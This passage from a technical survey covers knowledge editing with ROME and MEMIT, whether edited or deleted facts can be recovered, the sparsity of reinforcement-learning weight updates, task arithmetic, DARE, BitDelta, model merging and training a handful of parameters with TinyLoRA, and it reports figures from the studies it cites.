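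MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the vector the model should have after layer 8. The edit to layer 3 then makes a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector, the edit to layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer's edit because it alters the input to later layers.

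After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% on reworded prompts. Specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three measures, and it had begun to degrade by the 32nd edit.

The six matrices hold about 403 million weights, or about 7% of GPT-J, which is 40,000 changed weights per fact. A single ROME edit to the same model can change 67 million weights. The number of weights per fact therefore depends mostly on how many facts share an edit.

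### Finding a fact and editing it

ROME's edits worked best, on average, in the layers that causal tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm the tracing method. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers to test whether edits to an individual fact worked better where tracing had located it.

Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the standard choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked.

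ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which is evidence that a fact can be overridden from almost any layer. This also left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, but tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

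A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Where an edit is made may still affect how long it lasts, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* found, but Hase and colleagues did not measure that.

### Facts that should have changed too

Changing one fact usually changes others. If a singer gains a brother, the brother gains a sibling and the singer's mother gains a son. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, wrote tests for such consequences. Some tests require a logical inference, some combine the edited fact with another one, and some check that the edit still holds when the person is called by another name. Others check that the edit leaves alone the facts it shouldn't change. To be fair to the editing methods, they counted only successful edits and only questions whose supporting facts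 the model knew before the edit.

Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. Edits carried over well to other names for a subject, but much less well to logical consequences. ROME edits to GPT-J passed 53.8% of the tests of logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which the model has learned more related facts about.

When ROME failed these tests, the edit had usually changed the model's response about a related fact without making it correct. In a sample of 200 failures by Llama-7B, the model gave its original answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a different wrong answer in the rest.

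Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, beat ROME by 29 points on Llama-7B. So the model could work out many of the fact's consequences when it read the fact as text, but fewer after a rank-one edit.

Each ROME edit also changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle as its subject, so changing both takes two edits.

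### What repeated edits do to the model

Each edit disturbs other keys slightly, and the disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J gradually lost earlier edits and neighbouring facts before breaking down abruptly. It withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME before the breakdown. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most. General abilities depend heavily on those directions, and repeated edits progressively disrupt them. Protecting those directions preserved much more of the model's ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

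Newer editors have not removed the problem. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the five edited models fell to the level of guessing on MMLU. One was Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave unrelated knowledge alone. MEMIT lowered the same model's score only from 62.75% to 60.5%, but it reduced Mistral-7B to guessing. The standard measure of edit success stayed at 100% throughout. Anand estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit look somewhat worse.

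Even the surviving models had changed in ways that MMLU does not detect. Anand asked them questions about unedited facts and gave them one correct document, one outdated document and one deliberately misleading document. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 59.2% before the MEMIT edits to 45.4% after them.

Even a single edit can do damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single ROME edits to Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score for preserving unrelated answers from 56.7 to 23.4. The original tests on GPT-2 XL suggested far less damage.

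### Is the old fact gone?

ROME sets the output for one key in one layer, but nothing in its derivation removes the old fact. The model can still produce the old answer through other layers, or through the same layer when a different prompt produces a different key.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether editing could delete facts from GPT-J. They used ROME to make the model give a meaningless response in place of a fact it knew, and counted the fact as recovered if the true answer appeared among 20 candidates. Candidates drawn from the model's intermediate layers included the true answer up to 38% of the time, and candidates drawn from its answers to reworded questions included it 29% of the time. When the edit inserted a false answer instead, as in the original ROME tests, candidates from the intermediate layers included the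 true one in 99% of CounterFact cases.

Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only about 60 possible answers for each type of question and 20 candidates cover a good part of them. Luck is less likely to explain the 18% success rate with a single candidate.

Patil and colleagues then extended the edit to make the intermediate layers' predictions as uncertain as possible. Recovery from those layers dropped to 2.4%, but rewording the prompt still recovered the fact 28% of the time. More aggressive edits reduced that figure but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

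Attention may be one way an edited model still recovers the original fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that return to the original answer in certain contexts, and proposes that later attention layers carry the old information to the position where the model forms its answer.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, looked for a single input that would undo many edits at once. They edited three models with MEMIT and four newer methods, then trained a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the prompt, to bring back the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. When they tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts, the edited model's top answer matched the unedited model's 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a prefix of ordinary text. The prefix wasn't trained on the test facts, so the link between each subject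 and its old answer must have come from the edited model.

Training the prefix required the original answers to the first 1,000 facts and access to the unedited model, which an outsider may not have. But in a copy of Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT, a prefix of just one vector (4,096 numbers) already restored 57% of the old answers. The same vector worked for all the facts it restored, whereas MEMIT had computed a separate vector of that size for each fact it changed.

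## How much of a fine-tuning update does a new skill need?

ROME computes a single change to one matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them, but a skill rarely needs the whole update. Researchers have discarded a random 99% of an update, or reduced it to one bit per weight, and kept most of what the model had learned. Reinforcement learning appears to change few weights, largely because of the number format used to store them.

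### Weights that stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning (RL) left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged in ten models trained with seven algorithms. In one of the ten, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL, which taught it to reason without any supervised fine-tuning first.

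Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed weights, and only the normalisation layers hardly changed. The updates were also close to full rank, averaging more than 99% of the highest possible rank in the four models measured. They were sparse (most of their entries were zero) but not low-rank, much like the earlier example of 1,000 scattered entries. The 99% figure is less informative than it looks, though, because rank counts every independent component, however faint. If rounding disturbs a low-rank update irregularly, the result will probably have nearly full rank too.

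Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They tested this with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which rewards the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the final answer. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights ended at the same value as in the full run, and with PRIME 90.5% did. Most of that agreement was guaranteed, because the frozen weights were ones that the full run had left unchanged.

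The test scores are better evidence. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was 41.9% after the restricted DPO run and 40.3% after the full one. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the model scored 72.2% after the restricted PRIME run and 69.8% after the full one. So changing the other weights wasn't necessary to reach these scores, although it took a full training run to find out which weights could be left unchanged.

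### Steps too small to register

A weight can count as unchanged even if the optimizer computed an update for it at every training step. These models store their weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart and anything in between rounds to the nearest one. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, estimate that the smallest update that changes a stored weight w is roughly |w|/256.

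For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, and Adam, the standard optimiser, usually moves a weight by about that much in one step. It therefore takes some 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. A weight of 0.0005 has a threshold of only 0.000002, so a single step can change it. (The rule is approximate. The bfloat16 values around 0.02 are 0.000122 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them has to move by 0.000061, which takes 21 steps.)

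Training software normally preserves the small steps by adding them to a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, float32. It rounds this copy to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Steps in the same direction eventually add up to a change in the bfloat16 weights, while steps back and forth cancel out.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients and stored values in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, over 400 steps of RL on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A training machine can therefore send a 7-billion-weight model's new values to other machines as a 140 MB list of changes instead of a 14 GB file. Mukherjee and colleagues had concluded that 72% of the weights in one PRIME run were never updated. The gradient measurements suggest that such weights did receive updates, but that these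 were too small to change the stored values.

The clearest test is to remove the rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that repeating the same RL training in float32 produced models with identical performance but no sparsity in their weight updates. Learning the same skill to the same score can therefore change a minority of the weights in one number format and practically all of them in another.

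The count also depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. For Eurus-7b-kto, the model with the highest figure, Mukherjee and colleagues report that the unchanged share falls from 96.0% to 71.8% when the tolerance shrinks from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, so nearly a quarter of its weights changed by amounts between those two tolerances. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to any fixed tolerance, because a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. They used a tolerance of 0.1% of each weight's value, which catches every change in a stored bfloat16 number. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

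The measured share of unchanged weights depends heavily on the tolerance, even for a single model. Zhu and colleagues found that 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model trained with RL on mathematics, were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to the same model and reported 77.4%.

RL still changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning by either count. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to RL training on the model's own answers. The model already gives these answers a high probability, so learning from them takes only small adjustments. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

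The learning rate is another likely cause. RL tends to use smaller learning rates than supervised fine-tuning because large steps destabilise it. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, training became unstable at learning rates above roughly 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Comparisons of public models can't separate the two causes because the models usually differ in both training text and learning rate.

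### Which weights change most

Rounding explains why many small changes don't show, but not why some weights move further than others. Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained weights influence which weights RL changes. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, with different data and algorithms. For pairs of these models, they took one layer's query matrix and divided the number of weights that had changed in both models by the number that had changed in at least one. The ratio averaged 0.58, compared with the 0.43 expected if the changes were independent.

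Rounding alone would produce some of this overlap, because a given change is more likely to survive rounding in a small weight, and every run started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues do find that the visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance predicts.

They also find that the changes tend to avoid what they call principal weights, those at the positions where a low-rank approximation of each matrix has its largest entries. RL hardly rotated the directions in which the matrices amplify their input most, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. Measuring rotation doesn't depend on counting changed weights, so it gives better evidence that the two kinds of training change a model differently.

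In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's attention matrices without changing its outputs, then trained it with RL. The update's overlap with that of an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as strong causal evidence for their account. But the overlap would have fallen even if RL had changed the model's computation in exactly the same way in both runs, because a rotation spreads each old matrix entry over many new ones.

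Their most practical test was sparse fine-tuning, which trains only a chosen subset of the weights. They chose the subset from the pretrained model alone, without a full training run first. Training the roughly 70% of weights that were small or not principal closely followed the course of full RL and reached comparable accuracy. Training only the most principal half of the weights gave the worst results of the subsets they tried. Rounding may also have contributed to this, if many of those weights were large.

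The size of a fine-tuning update is a poor guide to how much it damages the model's other abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested related explanations on a small image classifier. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot, while the KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's on the new task explained 96%. In language models, the same KL measure explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found large weight changes that caused no forgetting and small ones that did.

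### Adding and subtracting a skill

The experiments so far compare finished models. Another way to study an update is to treat it as an object that one can scale, subtract or combine with others. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained.

They then construct a new model with weights

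θ_new = θ_pretrained + λτ,

where λ is a number chosen by testing on held-out data. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way, and the hope is that this makes the model worse at the task than it was before fine-tuning. To remove a skill by this method, one first has to train the model to be better at it.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite images, and subtracted each task vector in turn. They used ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, as the control. The figures are percentage accuracies for the largest of the three CLIP versions tested, averaged over the eight tasks.

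| Change to the model | Target task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Training to do worse on the task | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Subtracting the task vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, exactly as much as adding a random vector of the same size. The drop therefore seems to come from moving the weights that far in any direction. Subtraction also didn't fully remove the model's ability on the target tasks. Training the model to do worse on those tasks lowered its accuracy on them to 3.9%, but also destroyed most of its general ability.

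The same method also reduced toxic output from a language model. GPT-2 Large produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples, and fine-tuning it on toxic comments raised this to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments instead lowered the share only to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2. The subtraction changed what GPT-2 writes by default, but these results don't show that it lost the ability to write toxic text.

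Subtracting a task vector takes almost no computation once the vector exists, but it can change every weight in the model, which makes it one of the largest edits in this field by number of weights changed.

Adding task vectors combines skills. A model with two of the image-task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), except where the tasks were similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. They suggest this may be why the vectors interfere so little. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes near-orthogonality as a critical assumption behind addition, but cautions that combined updates can interact in ways a linear account doesn't predict.

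*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports experiments that replaced each fine-tuned CLIP model with a linear approximation. The approximation was markedly worse than the real model at adding task vectors, though better at subtracting them. This suggests that task arithmetic doesn't work only because models respond linearly to small changes. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) describes TaLoS, a method that trains only selected weights to produce sparse task vectors for addition and subtraction. Its subtraction test limits side effects by requiring the edited model to keep at least 95% of its performance on the control task.

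### Grafting a few thousand weights

A task vector may contain far more than the task requires. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest part of an update that would do. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks, most of them classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task they then built a "grafted" model, which takes a few weights from the fine-tuned model and all the others from the pretrained one. In symbols,

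θ_graft = γ × θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) × θ_pretrained,

where γ is a list with a 1 for every weight to transplant and a 0 for every other.

Picking the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning worked poorly when only a few were picked. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore used those weights as a starting point and adjusted γ by gradient descent to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or about 0.01% of the total, then recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences.

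Comparing the graft's accuracy with the fine-tuned model's slightly overstates how much of the improvement the graft keeps. In one task, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and guessing scores about 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the graft 84.7%, which is 96% of the accuracy but 91% of the improvement over guessing. The search for γ also used the task's own training examples, so some of the graft's skill may come from the choice of weights rather than the original fine-tuning.

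The few thousand weights in a graft are useless without the rest of the pretrained model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model did not work even if they kept 90% of the weights.

The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with the AdamW optimiser instead, they could find no small graft that performed well. They could find small grafts again when they penalised the total movement of the weights. Two models can therefore learn the same task equally well from the same data, even though only one of them allows a graft of 0.01% of its parameters.

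### Dropping most of an update at random

Grafting needs a careful search for the right weights. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, showed that with larger models one can choose the weights at random. Their method, DARE, resets each weight to its pretrained value with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, about a tenth of the changes survive, each ten times as large.

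The reason this works is easiest to see in one output of one matrix. The update adds Σⱼ δⱼxⱼ to that output, where δⱼ is the change in a weight and xⱼ is the input it multiplies. Each term survives with probability 1 − p, so its expected value under DARE is

(1 − p) × δⱼxⱼ / (1 − p) = δⱼxⱼ,

which is the same as before. The actual sum varies around the expected one, with variance

p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ (δⱼxⱼ)².

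For a sum of 4,096 equal terms, the typical error is about 5% of the total if p is 0.9, and about 16% if p is 0.99. The error shrinks relative to the total as the number of terms grows, which fits the finding that larger models tolerate a higher p. In a real model the terms differ in size and sign and partly cancel, so the relative error is greater. This error does little harm as long as the whole update contributes much less than the pretrained weights.

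In the experiments, dropping 90% of an update barely affected most models, and a 70-billion-weight model trained for mathematics kept nearly all of its GSM8K score after losing 99% of its update. Rescaling was necessary, because without it, dropping even 30% or 40% of the changes made results noticeably worse. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also reports that the models' loss was consistently lower with rescaling than without.

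DARE stops working when the changes are large. Supervised fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, but further pretraining on a large body of text moved them by up to about 0.03, and those models failed when most of the changes were dropped. Setting just 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves to zero, instead of dropping the changes to them, brought performance close to zero in some cases.

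Losing 99% of 70 billion weight changes still leaves 700 million. These were selected at random, and a different random selection should work about as well, so it is hard to attribute the skill to particular changed weights. The update seems to spread the same information over many of them.

### One bit per weight

DARE shrinks an update by removing changes. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept a change to every weight and discarded nearly all information about its size. For each matrix they replaced the update Δ with

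α × sign(Δ),

where sign(Δ) contains only +1s and −1s, and α is one number for the whole matrix, initially the average size of its changes. They then tuned the values of α so that the model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short pieces of ordinary web text.

They also approximated the same updates by matrices of rank 16 and rank 128, which allows a comparison between using few bits and using a low rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in Llama 2-7B, the model in this test, one bit per weight comes to 16,777,216 bits. A rank-128 approximation takes exactly the same number, because it needs 128 × 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each. The table shows the results for the update that turns Llama 2-7B into its chat version. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

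| Version of the update | Size per matrix | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | none | 13.6 | not tested |
| Full update | 32 MB | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs only, before tuning | 2 MB | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Signs only, after tuning | 2 MB | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Rank 128, before tuning | 2 MB | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Rank 128, after tuning | 2 MB | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| Rank 16, before tuning | 0.25 MB | 7.1 | 4.73 |
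| Rank 16, after tuning | 0.25 MB | 5.1 | 4.99 |

The signs preserved most of the update's effect, and Liu and colleagues found similarly small losses in models of up to 70 billion weights. The low-rank version of equal size was clearly worse in conversation. On mathematics the two were close before tuning, and most of the final gap arose because tuning helped one and hurt the other. Applying part of an update can be worse than applying none, since the rank-16 version was worse at mathematics than the model with no update.

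Liu and colleagues conclude that updates from full fine-tuning have fairly high rank. They measured how much of an update's total size its largest components account for, which is stronger evidence than a count of components. Yet Hu and colleagues had trained low-rank updates that did about as well as full fine-tuning on several tasks. The two findings are compatible because full fine-tuning doesn't require the update to be low-rank, so it can produce a high-rank update even when a low-rank one would work about as well. Compressing an update afterwards is also a different problem from training under the restriction from the start, as the methods that make updates tiny by design do.

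Sparse, low-rank and low-bit updates are small in different ways. BitDelta changes every weight, usually at high rank, but needs only one bit for each. After DARE with p = 0.99, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 168,000 changed entries, almost certainly at full rank. Sending their positions takes almost no space, because the recipient can regenerate them from the random seed. The changed values take about 0.3 MB at 16 bits each, less than a sixth of the space needed for BitDelta's one-bit signs.

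### Why sparse updates can be hard to combine

Wu and colleagues found that RL updates do not combine easily, even though two updates should seldom touch the same stored weights if RL changes few of them. They took pairs of public models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and merged each pair in several ways, the simplest of which was to average their weights. The scores are percentages on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

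| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| First RL model | 87.3 | 72.5 |
| Second RL model | 90.8 | 80.1 |
| Average of the two RL models | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| First SFT model | 86.8 | 71.5 |
| Second SFT model | 86.2 | 45.5 |
| Average of the two SFT models | 94.2 | 71.9 |

The average of the two RL models did worse than the starting model, which had neither update. More elaborate merging methods, including one based on DARE, also scored below the starting model on both tests. The two SFT models improved when merged, but some of that improvement was only a recovery, because the second model had lost much of its ability on MATH and averaging mostly restored it. Averaging two smaller SFT models gave a MATH score of 45.3%, below the 57.2% of the better one.

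Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call a "sparsity curse". Updates from separate RL runs were nearly orthogonal, and they propose that each run produces its own fragile shortcut, which averaging disrupts. Near-orthogonality can't be the whole explanation, because Ilharco and colleagues suggested it as a reason task vectors combine well. Direct conflicts between updates also seem too rare to explain the damage. Only 11.5% of the weights changed in both RL models in the table, and 5.6% moved in opposite directions.

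The researchers also plotted the internal activity of merged and unmerged models with 1.5 billion weights. The merged SFT model's activity fell in a region shared with the models it was made from, while the merged RL model's activity fell in an unstable zone between narrow peaks. This fits the idea of fragile shortcuts, but the plots cover only one pair of each kind and two dimensions of the activity.

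When two updates push a weight in opposite directions, SAR-Merging keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. It then drops some of the smaller changes at random and rescales the rest, much as DARE does. The merged RL model scored 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Both scores were far better than the simple average's, but the MATH score was still slightly below the starting model's.

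Different skills were also hard to combine. Wu and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a programming model, both trained with RL, whose updates conflicted in only 1.9% of the weights. The programming model alone scored 36.6% on HumanEval. Averaging the two models lowered the score to 15.2%, and SAR-Merging raised it to 30.9%.

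## How few numbers can be trained to bring out a capability?

Reinforcement learning with only 13 adjustable numbers raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all of its weights raised the score to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement. Restricting training from the start in this way produces a far smaller update than DARE or BitDelta achieved by shrinking a finished one. Each adjustable number may change a great many weights, so the number of weights changed may be much larger than 13.

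### Training in a random subspace

The idea is older than large language models. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained small networks whose D weights could move only in a few randomly chosen directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training starts with z at zero and changes only z. Li and colleagues increased d until the network performed well enough, and called that value of d the task's intrinsic dimension.

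"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" explains intrinsic dimension with a toy problem in which 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten equations: the first hundred add up to 1, the next hundred add up to 2, and so on up to 10. Only a short vector z is trained, and a fixed random projection turns it into changes to all 1,000 numbers. If z has ten numbers, some choice of them will almost always satisfy all ten equations. If it has nine, there will almost never be a solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, although all 1,000 numbers may change. A low intrinsic dimension means that a task puts few constraints on the weights, not that it depends on few weights.

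On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained numbers to reach 90% of its normal accuracy. Li and colleagues chose 90% because a stricter threshold gave erratic results. Matching a well-tuned network exactly could take nearly as many numbers as there were weights. The number needed to reach 90%, called the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24. Extra weights gave a network more ways to solve the task but hardly changed how many trained numbers it needed to find one.

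### Starting from a pretrained model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, a random matrix with 1,000 columns would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transformation that doesn't require storing the whole matrix.

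RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers for a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 for a similar test on pairs of questions. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. These figures also use the 90% threshold, which is 90% of the fully trained model's score, not of its improvement over guessing. If full training reaches 85% on a two-way choice, where guessing scores 50%, the threshold is 76.5%, or only about three quarters of the improvement.

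Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining never used the tasks' data. Harder tasks needed more numbers throughout. Across many published models, larger ones generally needed fewer numbers, whereas size had made little difference to Li and colleagues' untrained networks. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the count as the length of a description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model, so that better pretraining shortens the description. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later defined a similar measure in bits.

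*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) uses a more demanding measure, the share of the gap closed between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap. Closing 95% took roughly a hundred times as many, from thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held for several model families and sizes, including reasoning models. The researchers treat their counts as upper bounds. The 50% figure is the best case, so training 100 random parameters won't close half the gap on every task.

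### How TinyLoRA works

The 13-number result comes from TinyLoRA, a method that Morris and colleagues developed because even rank-one LoRA trains two long vectors for every matrix. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, takes the vectors from the pretrained matrix itself. Any matrix W is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads the input along one direction, scales it, and writes the result along another direction. The singular value decomposition finds these pieces and ranks them by how much they scale. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest pieces, with their writing directions in U, their scales in Σ and their reading directions in V, and trains a small r by r matrix R:

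W' = W + UΣRVᵀ.

With r = 2, R has four entries. Each entry sets how much the input's component along one of the two input directions adds to the matrix's output along one of the two output directions.

TinyLoRA goes further by building R from fixed random matrices P₁, ..., Pₙ:

W' = W + UΣ(t₁P₁ + ... + tₙPₙ)Vᵀ.

Only the numbers t₁, ..., tₙ change during training. If n is 1, the random matrix fixes the pattern of the change to the weights in advance, and training sets only the size and sign of that change.

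Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with seven matrices each (four for attention and three for the MLP), so one number per matrix makes 196 numbers. Morris and colleagues reduced this by letting several matrices share a number. If 16 matrices share each number, there are 12 full groups and one group of four, which makes 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

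The change is much larger by other counts. The 13 numbers can change nearly every entry of all 196 matrices, which together hold billions of weights. Morris and colleagues set r to 2 in their main experiments, so the change to each matrix can have a rank of two. To use the 26 bytes, the recipient also needs the original weights to recompute U, Σ and V, and the random seed to generate the P matrices.

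Raising r above 2 made results worse, perhaps because it made the few trained numbers harder to optimise. Sharing a number among matrices at similar depths worked better than sharing it among matrices of the same type. For a given number of bytes, storing fewer numbers in 32 bits each worked better than storing more numbers in 16 bits each.

### What the 13 numbers achieved

For the main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 8,523 hard mathematics problems. The table gives percentage scores on four of the six tests and the average over all six. AIME and AMC are American school competitions. The last column gives each row's improvement in the average as a share of the improvement from full training.

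| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 100% |

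The two competitions account for 6.2 of the 9.8 points that training 13 numbers added to the average, but they have only 30 and 40 problems, so the exact shares are unreliable. Training 49 numbers gave a slightly lower average (49.6) than training 13. The first and last rows come from an earlier study whose training settings Morris and colleagues followed, so the comparison with full training uses results from two sets of experiments.

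In separate experiments that trained on GSM8K alone, Morris and colleagues raised the model's score from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. In the table, the same model scores 88.2% before training, and training 13 numbers adds less than four points. The 12-point difference between the untrained scores must come from how each study ran the test, for example from the prompt or the way it extracted answers. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have been possible with a better test set-up and no training.

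The smaller Qwen2.5-3B shows the same problem more clearly. Morris and colleagues report that in one experiment, a tiny update raised its GSM8K score by more than ten points, to 70%. But in their main results, the untrained 3B model scores 76.0%.

### Longer answers and familiar problems

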